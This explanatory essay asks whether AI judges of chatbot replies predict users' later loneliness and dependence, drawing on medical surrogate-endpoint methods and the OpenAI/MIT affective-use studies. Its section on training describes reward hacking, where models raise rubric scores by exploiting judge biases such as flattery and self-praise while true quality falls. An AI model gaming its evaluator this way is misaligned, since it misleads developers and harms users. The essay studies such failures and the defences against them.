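Loneliness scores in the trial started at an average of 2.22 on the 1–4 scale, so they could move in either direction. Dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20, where 1 is the lowest possible score. A participant who fully disagreed with nine of the eleven statements about problematic use, and chose the next option up on the other two, would score 1.18. Dependence scores were low partly because several items describe extreme states, such as an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant, and few people who have chatted for five minutes a day will agree with them.

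An average dependence score near the bottom of the scale can combine many users at the lowest score with a smaller group well above it. If seven in ten people scored exactly 1 and three in ten scored 2.5, the average would be 1.45 and the standard deviation 0.69, close to the 0.73 in the trial. Those seven in ten could not score any lower, so the scale would miss any reduction in their dependence. In about half of all pairs of users, both people would score 1, so there would be no difference for a judge to predict.

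Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence and problematic use only after a week of chatting, because the questions are about the chatbot each participant had received. If some people became attached in the first few days, the trial would have counted that attachment as part of their starting level.

### Answers that fit expectations

Participants often guess what a study is about, and some give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. People paid to give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel better and report that they do. Zhao and colleagues therefore had their control group give up AI for one day. Both groups could then form similar expectations, although the control group knew after a day that their part was over.

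Two weeks after the experiment, people who had abstained for the full period reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group. The ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no reliable difference. Demand effects may partly explain the discrepancy, but the records left out other AI assistants and came from only some participants, so a real difference might have gone undetected. Researchers have no comparable records for checking self-reported loneliness.

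The short UCLA scale never uses the word "lonely", and *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees* explains that this is meant to reduce biased answers. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues asked people directly whether they felt lonely. Among the Chinese adolescents, the eight-item scale correlated 0.71 with that direct question, so the two are related but not interchangeable. People may be least candid about problematic use, where one item is about having deceived family, friends or a therapist about time spent with the chatbot. Someone who lies to their family about it may well lie to a researcher, which would push the score closer to the scale's minimum.

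### When outcomes conflict

Suppose Martin moves to a new town after a divorce and talks to a chatbot most evenings for four weeks. The table shows his scores and also gives each change in standard deviations of the trial's early scores.

| Outcome | Early score | Week 4 | Change | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.75 | 2.25 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| Social network (0–5) | 2.50 | 2.33 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
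| Dependence (1–5) | 1.20 | 2.40 | +1.20 | +1.64 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.18 | 1.55 | +0.36 | +1.04 |

Martin is less lonely and more dependent, and his habit of turning to the chatbot could explain both. The UCLA items don't specify human company, so he may count the chatbot and no longer agree that he has nobody to turn to. Some users think of chatbots as confidants, and Zhang and colleagues adapted a Lubben question to ask how many chatbots people feel at ease discussing private matters with.

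A judge that scored the chatbot's replies highly would have been right about Martin's loneliness but wrong about his dependence. Group averages for loneliness and dependence can also conflict. In the MIT trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

Combining the scales into one number would not solve the problem, because the result depends on how each scale is weighted. Weighting by standard deviation isn't neutral either. Martin's problematic use rose by a full standard deviation when he moved four answers up one step each. That looks large only because nearly everyone else was at the bottom of the scale, which made the standard deviation small.

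A developer who compared a judge's scores with all four outcomes could also report only the one that matched best. If the scores were unrelated to any of the outcomes and the outcomes were independent of each other, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Correlation between the outcomes would lower that figure somewhat, but testing more outcomes or time points would raise it.

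The usual remedy is to name a primary outcome, with its scale and date, before collecting data. Fang and colleagues preregistered four key outcomes without ranking them. Zhao and colleagues preregistered separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state, and corrected for multiple tests on their other well-being and social measures. In their study, loneliness fell but emotional state did not reliably change. For users like Martin, a developer could name loneliness at four weeks as the primary outcome and also state in advance how large a rise in dependence would count as a failure.

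Which outcome to prioritise depends partly on values. Anthropic's concern with reliance and isolation would be a reason to prioritise dependence and contact with other people. None of the five scales closely matches OpenAI's concern with how people reach their own decisions. The nearest measure in these studies is Zhao and colleagues' questionnaire on psychological needs, which covers feelings of autonomy and competence.

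### Four weeks, a year and the long term

Four weeks is long enough to detect whether people use a chatbot more, see others less or feel lonelier. It may be too short for dependence scores to rise from the bottom of the scale, and the time of year can affect the results. Average loneliness fell slightly during the MIT trial, but every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

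Some effects may appear only after a study would normally have ended. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks were less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 SD during the trial and 0.16 SD two weeks afterwards. The two figures come from different statistical models, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, so the effect may not have grown. Competence and autonomy did not differ reliably between the groups at the end of the trial, but both were 0.18 SD higher at the later survey among those who had given up AI for two weeks.

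Following people for a year can show whether patterns last, but many participants drop out. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 439 of their 1,182 participants (37%). They lost the rest mainly because those people were no longer active on the recruitment site. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, and heavy chatbot users were less likely to. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, but the second figure covers only those who came back, so some of the drop probably reflects who returned. The researchers adjusted their main models for such differences, but they acknowledge that they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

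Two surveys also can't show what happened between them. The second survey measured chatbot use and well-being in the same questionnaire, so lower well-being may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. The chatbot may also have changed, but Zhang and colleagues had no information about Character.AI's updates. A welfare verdict on a reply from the first month might therefore concern a version the company had since replaced.

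Most people would not call four weeks or a year long-term. Anthropic's phrase "long-term flourishing" doesn't specify a period, and could cover the length of a marriage or a career. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nobody has followed its users for a decade. Any claim about such periods has to rely on a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome.

Loneliness at four weeks would be a good surrogate for long-term loneliness if people whom a chatbot had made lonelier by then were still lonelier years later. Lonely people tend to stay lonely, but most of this stability comes from differences between people that existed before the study began. A change that a chatbot causes in a month could fade much faster.

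## How to test whether a score predicts a later outcome

An AI judge scores each reply. Someone who chats every day for four weeks may have several hundred judge scores but only one final loneliness score from a questionnaire, so researchers first have to combine each person's judge scores into a single number. Treating each reply as a separate data point would make the sample look larger than it is, because a thousand users with fifty replies each still have only a thousand final loneliness scores.

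### From many replies to one score per person

The table shows four ways to summarise the scores of three invented users, who each got six replies. The trend is the slope, in points per reply, of the straight line that best fits a user's scores.

| | Ruth | Tom | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in order | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.17 |
| Worst reply | 3 | 2 | 1 |
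| Share below 3 | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| Trend | −0.46 | +0.46 | +0.26 |

Each summary ranks the users differently. Irene has the best mean and the worst single reply, and Tom has the lowest mean and the steepest improvement. Suppose four weeks later Ruth is the least lonely, Tom comes next and Irene is the loneliest. The worst-reply score would have predicted that order exactly, while the mean would have ranked Irene as the least lonely. A developer could therefore conclude from the same eighteen scores that the judge works or that it fails, depending on the summary used.

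The right way to summarize a user's scores depends on how replies affect people. A mean makes sense if many small effects add up and a good reply can make up for a bad one. The worst reply's score makes more sense if a single incident causes the harm, as when a user follows advice to cut off her sister. A trend in the scores might reveal that a chatbot is gradually encouraging someone to rely on it.

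People who chat more are more likely to have a bad worst reply, simply because they get more replies. If one reply in twenty scored 1 at random, 40% of users with ten replies would have at least one score of 1, compared with 95% of users with sixty. The worst score would then mostly measure how much people chat. If heavy users also tend to be lonelier, the judge would seem to predict loneliness when a simple message count would do as well. The share of a user's replies that score below a threshold doesn't rise with use in this way, though it varies widely for someone with only a few replies.

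Averaging over more replies also makes a person's score more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how much a longer test improves reliability, gives the gain:

reliability of the mean of k replies = k × reliability of one / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one)

If one reply's score has a reliability of 0.2 as a measure of the replies a user generally gets, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean score of ten replies a reliability of 0.71. The formula treats the replies as interchangeable samples, so it doesn't apply to a trend in a user's scores.

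Researchers need to choose both the summary and the primary outcome before they see the results. Testing four summaries instead of one against each of four outcomes raises the chance that a judge with no predictive value passes at least one test from about 19% to 56%, if the tests are independent.

### Correlation and measurement error

When each person has one score and one outcome, the usual measure of how the two are related is the correlation coefficient, r. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for, so with an r of 0.30, the scores account for 9% of the variation.

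Random error in either measure pulls r toward zero. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the judge's score × reliability of the outcome)

The true r is the correlation researchers would find if they could measure both things without error. If the true r is 0.30 and the reliability is 0.7 for the judge's score and 0.8 for the questionnaire, the observed r is 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.22. The score then accounts for about 5% of the variation in questionnaire results instead of 9%.

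Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the true r, but the answer depends on the reliabilities they enter. An observed 0.22 becomes 0.30 with reliabilities of 0.7 for the judge and 0.8 for the questionnaire, and about 0.41 with 0.5 and 0.6. Underestimating the reliabilities therefore makes the judge look better than it is. For a developer, who will always use the judge with its noise, it makes sense to correct only for the questionnaire's unreliability, which gives about 0.25.

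Using the change in loneliness as the outcome makes the error worse. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 at both the start and the end, the scores are equally spread out both times, and they correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the change is then (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.33, because subtracting removes most of what is stable about a person and keeps the errors of both surveys. A true r of 0.30 would appear as 0.14. Researchers therefore often predict the final score and include the starting score in the same equation:

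final loneliness = a + b × judge's score + c × starting loneliness

Here b is the difference in final loneliness that goes with one extra point from the judge, among people who started out equally lonely.

### Confounding by need

Starting loneliness also belongs in the equation because it can affect which replies people get. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 lonely users and 1,000 others. The lonely users tell the chatbot about their evenings alone, so it can suggest ringing a friend, which earns points under the rubric. As a result, 80% of them get high-scored replies. The others mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets, and only 20% get high-scored replies. The table gives the number of people in each group and their average loneliness four weeks later, on a scale from 1 to 4.

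| | High-scored replies | Low-scored replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 800 people, 2.9 | 200 people, 3.0 |
| Other users | 200 people, 1.9 | 800 people, 2.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 2.70 | 1,000 people, 2.20 |

Within each group, people with high-scored replies end up 0.1 points less lonely. Pooling the groups makes the same people look 0.5 points lonelier. The average for people with high-scored replies is (800 × 2.9 + 200 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 2.70, and for people with low-scored replies it is (200 × 3.0 + 800 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 2.20. The pooled comparison mostly compares lonely people with people who were never lonely. This is confounding, a link between two things that arises because a third thing affects both. Doctors face the same problem when they compare patients on a strong drug with patients on a mild one, since sicker patients tend to get the strong one.

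Comparing people within each group solves the problem here because the researchers know exactly who was lonely at the start. A questionnaire would be less exact. Suppose it puts 10% of each group in the other group. The group it labels lonely then contains 900 lonely people and 100 others. Within that group, people with high-scored replies average 2.87 and those with low-scored replies average 2.69, so high-scored replies look 0.18 points worse. The result is the same in the other group. Even after adjusting for loneliness, the researchers would get the direction of the effect wrong.

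Researchers may also fail to measure something that matters, such as a recent bereavement. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a review of cancer trials, that one can adjust for known factors but not for unknown ones. Technology companies have run into the same limit. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which pools what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about forecasting long-term effects, cites a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers could compare estimates from statistical adjustment with the true effect found in the experiment. The adjusted estimates used rich data on listeners and several standard techniques, yet they were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

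Randomising avoids the problem. If a coin toss decides which replies each user gets, about half of the lonely people and about half of the others will get high-scored replies. With an even split, the averages in the example would be 2.40 and 2.50, and the pooled comparison would show the true benefit of 0.1.

Confounding can also make a judge look accurate when it can't tell good replies from bad ones. A judge usually reads the user's messages along with the reply. If it marks a reply down whenever the user sounds hopeless, its scores will predict loneliness four weeks later even if every reply was equally good. A developer could still use such a judge to find users who may need help. But its scores would not show which replies help, and training on them could teach the chatbot to steer people away from talking about despair.

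### The Prentice criteria

A developer deciding whether to release a new version wants to know whether it will make users lonelier. If the developer bases that decision on the judge's score, the score is a surrogate for later loneliness. Medical researchers have long relied on surrogates such as tumour size, because waiting to count deaths can take years.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, quotes him, a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers commonly use to test this. In a trial that randomly gives users an old or a new chatbot, they would be:

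- users of the new version end up less lonely;
- the new version gets higher scores from the judge;
- people with higher scores end up less lonely;
- among people with the same score, the version they used makes no further difference to loneliness.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Among users whose replies got the same score, average loneliness must be the same whichever version they used. Suppose half of the old version's users get high-scored replies and 80% of the new version's do. Loneliness at four weeks averages 2.4 after high-scored replies and 2.5 after low-scored ones, whichever version people used. The overall average is then 2.45 for the old version and 2.42 for the new. The whole improvement of 0.03 comes from more users getting high-scored replies, so the judge's scores capture it.

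Suppose the new version also keeps people up late chatting, which the rubric doesn't cover, and that this adds 0.05 to its users' loneliness at every score. Their average loneliness becomes 2.47. The new version still earns higher scores, and higher scores still go with less loneliness among its users, but they end up lonelier than the old version's users.

The criteria are hard to apply. The last condition is usually tested by checking whether the version's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant after adjusting for scores. In a small trial almost any effect will fail to reach significance, so a surrogate can pass for that reason alone. A surrogate can also pass without helping to cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind the criteria doesn't account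 for factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as need does in the example of the 2,000 users. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a newer reporting checklist for medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) adds that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

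### The surrogate paradox and the heart-drug trial

Statisticians call cases like the chatbot that keeps people up late the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper's example is a group of heart drugs.

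After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. Nobody had shown that they did when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, as its *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged. The investigators first checked whether a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it did to the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

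The extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but more of the patients taking the drugs died. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths, but without a trial that counted deaths, doctors would have taken the suppressed beats as evidence of benefit. A welfare judge could mislead in the same way. Suppose that, in past conversations, users did better when the chatbot mentioned their friends, because people who had friends to mention were less isolated. If the judge rewards such mentions, a new version that mentions friends in every reply would score higher, but it might not help its users, or might annoy them so much that they stop talking to anyone.

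### Predicting effects rather than people

The statisticians Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs separated two questions that the heart drugs had shown to be different. The first, individual-level surrogacy, is whether people with a better surrogate score have a better outcome. The second, trial-level surrogacy, is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can test the first in a single group of patients, but the second requires several randomised trials, each of which estimates a treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the outcome. The usual measure of trial-level surrogacy is R², the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for.

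Buyse and colleagues give an example of a measure that predicts which patients will do well but hardly predicts which drugs will help them. The measure is whether any invasive breast cancer remains at surgery in women who have had drug treatment first. In data from 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women with no cancer left had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the other women (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across the trials, a treatment's effect on this measure accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (R² = 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25). Survival without relapse was a much better surrogate in eight trials of a treatment given after surgery, where the effect on it accounted for 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

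The researchers offer three explanations for results like the one with 12 trials. A drug may affect survival by routes that the surrogate doesn't measure. Factors such as the stage of the tumour may affect both the surrogate and survival, so the two are correlated even when neither causes the other. And doctors may act on the surrogate. If they give more aggressive treatment to women who still have cancer at surgery, women given a less effective first drug may end up with the same survival rate as the others. Something similar would happen if a company ran a judge on live conversations and sent users with low-scoring replies to a human counsellor. Those users might then do as well as everyone else, and the judge's scores would seem to predict nothing.

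Surrogates can also become worse predictors as treatments change. In advanced bowel cancer, time without the disease getting worse had a trial-level R² of 0.98 for survival in ten trials from a period when patients had few other treatments to try next. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Similarly, the results of testing a welfare judge on last year's chatbot may not apply to this year's.

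*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to AI judges. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each product change as a trial and asks whether changes that raise an automated score also improve what users do. He proves that individual-level surrogacy (in Prentice's sense) can hold exactly while effects on the score give no information about effects on the outcome. He also proves that effects on the score can predict effects on the outcome when individual-level surrogacy fails.

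Measurement error weakens the trial-level link, just as it weakens the correlation between people. Because R² is a squared correlation, the observed R² is the true R² times both reliabilities, with no square root. In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the effects on the score and 0.5 for the effects on the outcome, so the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. A company could therefore dismiss a useful judge because the company's past experiments were too small to measure these effects reliably.

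Errors can also make the link look stronger than it is. Chance differences between two groups of users can affect both the score and the outcome, for example if one group happens to contain more cheerful people. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by reshuffling users at random into imaginary experiments, in which the true effect of every "treatment" is zero. The estimated effects on the two measures will still be correlated if the measures themselves are correlated across people.

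Pooling different sorts of changes can also create a false link between the score and the outcome. Schultzberg constructs two sets of changes, each with an R² of zero. One set has higher average effects on both the score and the outcome, so pooling them produces an R² of 0.81. A developer could make this mistake by pooling small edits to a chatbot's instructions with replacements of the whole model, if the new models were better at everything. The test would show that the judge can tell an old model from a much better one, which would not help much in choosing between two similar versions.

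A judge that is slightly less accurate on one version than on the other can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. The old version gives good replies 63% of the time and the new version 65%, so the new one is 2 points better. If the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, it will pass 58.3% of the new version's replies and 58.55% of the old version's, making the new version appear 0.25 points worse. Running the judge on more replies would reduce random error but would not correct this result. Human ratings can reveal the problem if raters score samples from both versions.

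Schultzberg also tested an AI judge on real experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. In 183 experiments, the effects on this rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. Noise doesn't explain the weak link, because both measures were fairly reliable and the figure is corrected for measurement error. Schultzberg deliberately chose a rating that measures something different from clicks, to show that a precise score can still fail to predict an outcome. A judge that rewards gentle replies may predict loneliness just as poorly.

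Other companies report better results. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes product changes for companies to test, and reports a correlation of 0.67 between an AI judge's overall scores for the proposals and their later results with users. The figure comes from the system's developers, and the outcomes were not about anyone's well-being, but the result shows that an AI judge's scores can correlate with later outcomes.

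### The surrogate index

One early measure may miss part of an effect, so researchers can combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that needs two sets of data. An experiment supplies the effects of a treatment on the early measures. A second dataset follows other people long enough to record both the early measures and the long-term outcome, but doesn't need to include the treatment. The surrogate index is the long-term outcome that the second dataset predicts for a person with given early measures and background:

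surrogate index = average long-term outcome, given early measures and background

Suppose a survey has followed people for two years. In a simple linear model, each extra point of loneliness at four weeks goes with 0.5 points more loneliness at two years, and each extra hour a day with other people at four weeks goes with 0.1 points less. In an experiment, a new chatbot lowers loneliness at four weeks by 0.10 points but also cuts time with other people by 0.2 hours a day. The predicted effect on loneliness at two years is 0.5 × (−0.10) + (−0.1) × (−0.2), or −0.03. The drop in time with other people cancels part of the benefit. The weights come from the survey data rather than the developer's opinion. The judge's average score could be added to the model as a third early measure. If it didn't improve the forecast, its weight would be close to zero.

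The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that nothing hidden affects both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which randomisation ensures. Surrogacy is Prentice's demanding condition that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Comparability means that the early measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both datasets. This could fail if the two-year survey began before chatbots were common, because an hour with other people might have meant something different then. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions can't be tested together with the two datasets alone, because no one in them has both a treatment and a long-term outcome on record.

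The surrogate index was tested on a California job-training experiment with four sites and nine years of follow-up. The long-term results for one site, Riverside, were set aside and predicted from early results there and data from the other three sites. Predictions from the first six quarters came close to the real long-term effects. For average employment, the index also gave standard errors 35% smaller than the full follow-up did. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index from the first month onward matched the effect later measured on 18 months of revenue.

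Employment in one year is close to employment in the next, though, and the same goes for revenue. Sigerson and colleagues report that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a predictor. At Netflix, decisions based on results after two weeks agreed with those based on results after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts considered reversals of direction rare, with a few exceptions such as changes to the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A chatbot becoming more flattering would arguably be a change of this sort. In all these cases, the companies measured business results rather than well-being.

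For a welfare judge, the early measure of the outcome would be a short loneliness survey after a week or two, which is a harder baseline to beat than chance. If eight survey questions in the second week predict loneliness at six months better than the judge does, the judge would be of limited use in experiments, although it can score people who never answer surveys.

### When training raises the score

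The tests so far treat the judge as an observer whose scores have no influence on the replies. Training changes the replies themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + noise

The bias comes from whatever the judge overrates, such as long replies, flattery or a reply's claims about its own merits. Training can raise the total score by increasing the bias as easily as by improving quality.

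Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a reply's quality, how far the reply exploits the judge's bias, and noise, and that the three are unrelated. Before training, their variances are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so the correlation between score and quality is √(1 / 1.5), or 0.82. After training, replies vary less in quality and more in how far they exploit the bias. The variances are now 0.25, 1 and 0.25, and the correlation falls to √(0.25 / 1.5), or 0.41. A validation study from before the training would have given the developer false confidence, even though the judge and its rubric have not changed.

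*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example of this. The researchers trained a model on rubric scores for medical questions and also tracked its score on a separate benchmark of difficult health questions. Both scores rose at first, but the benchmark score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower at step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak. The benchmark also scores replies, so the experiment shows that a model can get worse by an independent written standard while its training score rises, but it involved no patients.

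How soon training does harm depends on which outputs the judge gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model with five possible outputs. When the flawed score overrated bad outputs that were rare at first, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then dropped to 0.40 as the optimisation grew stronger. When the flawed score overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. A study of ordinary conversation records could find a judge's mistakes about common replies, but the records would contain few or none of the rare replies that training later makes common.

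Developers can slow the loss. The Rubric Dropout method leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's weak points before training starts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the scoring model on new human feedback helps, but less each time. Collecting new feedback from raters might take days, but collecting new data on loneliness at four weeks takes at least four weeks, and the model may have changed again by then.

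Choosing between finished versions by their scores also optimizes for the score, though less strongly than training does. One expert in the workshop by Sigerson and colleagues described how a company might find a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then try to raise day 7 activity by sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

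A release rule based on scores also removes the evidence that could show it is failing. Schultzberg works out a rule for a judge with a trial-level R² of 0.6, far stronger than the 2% he found for headlines. The company accepts a 10% risk that a change it releases without an experiment is no better than what it replaces. It could then release 14% of changes and reject 6% on the judge's score alone, but would have to run experiments on the other 80%. Because it would measure outcomes only for changes with middling scores, its experiments could look the same as before even if high-scoring changes stopped helping users. Schultzberg's remedy is to also run controlled experiments on a random sample of high-scoring changes.

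## The 2025 OpenAI and MIT studies as a test of automated ratings

To test whether a score predicts an outcome, researchers need both for the same users. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collected both in two studies. They announced the studies on 21 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. One is the four-week trial that supplied many of the loneliness and dependence scores discussed so far, and the other covers ordinary use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both studies, which use the same automated ratings.

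### How EmoClassifiersV1 flags a conversation

OpenAI's researchers wrote EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 prompts. Each prompt has a language model check a conversation for one affective cue, meaning a sign that emotion plays a real part in the exchange. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. These classifiers are AI judges, but their task is narrower than judging a user's welfare.

| Level | What the model labels | Number | Examples |
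|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | A whole conversation | 5 | Loneliness, vulnerability, possible dependence |
| Narrow | A user's message | 12 | Seeking support, preferring the chatbot to people |
| Narrow | A chatbot's message | 6 | Pet names, claims to be sentient, demands on the user |
| Narrow | A message and its reply | 2 | Deeply personal questions, titles such as "girlfriend" |

The broad classifiers run first. Each narrow classifier is linked to one or more broad ones and runs only if at least one of them returns a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but mistakes by the broad classifiers can carry over to the narrow ones. For example, if every broad classifier returns a no for a chat about train times, a pet name in that chat will go uncounted.

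In the trial, the narrow classifiers ran on every message separately, and one yes was enough to flag the whole conversation. Long conversations are therefore more likely to be false alarms, much as people who get more replies are more likely to have at least one low score. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tried out a correction:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The result is the probability that K messages picked at random include at least one flagged message. If K is 10, one flagged message in a 40-message conversation gives a score of 0.25 instead of 1.

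With the correction, the pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's because those users tend to have longer conversations. Phang and colleagues used the uncorrected scores for their other results because they are easier to interpret. Conversation length therefore explains some of the difference between heavy and light users in those results.

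The classifiers flag cues but don't measure welfare. Only eight of them cover what the chatbot did. A flag for seeking support shows that a user wanted comfort, whatever the quality of the reply, and a pet name may be harmless to one person and part of an unhealthy attachment for another. To judge welfare from the flags, someone would have to decide which cues are bad, for whom and by how much.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but published no accuracy figures. They present the results as descriptive statistics about how people use ChatGPT and accept that the classifiers will sometimes mislabel a conversation.

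### Three million conversations on ChatGPT

The platform study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, because the researchers expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. From late 2024 they followed two groups. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by messages sent in this mode on at least one day joined the "power users" and stayed in that group for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of the feature's users.

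OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. In mid-November 2024 they offered users a pop-up survey of eleven questions, such as whether they considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset to lose access to it. They received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users.

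Power users triggered all the classifiers more often than control users did, and the one for pet names more than twice as often. But emotional use was concentrated in a few people even among the power users. In a sample of about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, the typical user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations, while for each of those classifiers a few people triggered it in over half of theirs.

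Cues this rare are hard to count accurately. Suppose chatbots use pet names in one conversation in a hundred, and the classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. About half its flags would be wrong. It would still classify 99% of conversations correctly, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that its flags for a rare cue are reliable.

Phang and colleagues then compared the classifiers' flags with survey answers, which they could do only for the roughly 400 respondents who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and triggered more of the narrow ones for expressing affection, treating the chatbot as human and seeking support. The researchers plotted the average rate for each survey answer, with standard errors, but did not calculate a correlation, so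 it is unclear how well the flags would predict one person's answer.

Users' own survey answers agree with the classifiers, which is evidence that the classifiers detect something real. It is weak evidence that they could forecast anything, because the conversations and the survey came from the same period. A user who calls ChatGPT a friend in conversation and then agrees with that description in a survey has also given OpenAI the same information twice. The survey did not measure loneliness. The questions closest to an outcome asked about losing access to ChatGPT and about whether using it had changed people's desire to be with others.

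The 400 were also unusual users. All were power users who had chosen to fill in a survey that appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

Phang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each power user's daily rate of flags. The trend was flat or downward for most users and upward for a small group. They could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the rises. The declines are ambiguous too, because people were classed as power users on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and many would have returned to their usual habits anyway.

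A separate check of 398,707 conversations shows that such records can be misleading. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones, so a developer might have concluded that voice makes people more emotional. The researchers found no clear evidence of this in the trial, where they assigned people to voice or text. The chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either kind of voice. Phang and colleagues suggest that on the platform, people who want emotional engagement choose voice.

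### The trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial and gave each a ChatGPT account that ran GPT-4o. They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modalities with three types of conversation.

The modalities were text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, with both voices using Advanced Voice Mode. The engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions, while the neutral voice was instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient" whatever the user felt. Participants in the personal condition got a daily prompt on a subject such as their most treasured memory. Those in the non-personal condition got daily prompts on practical subjects such as saving money. The rest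 chose their own topics.

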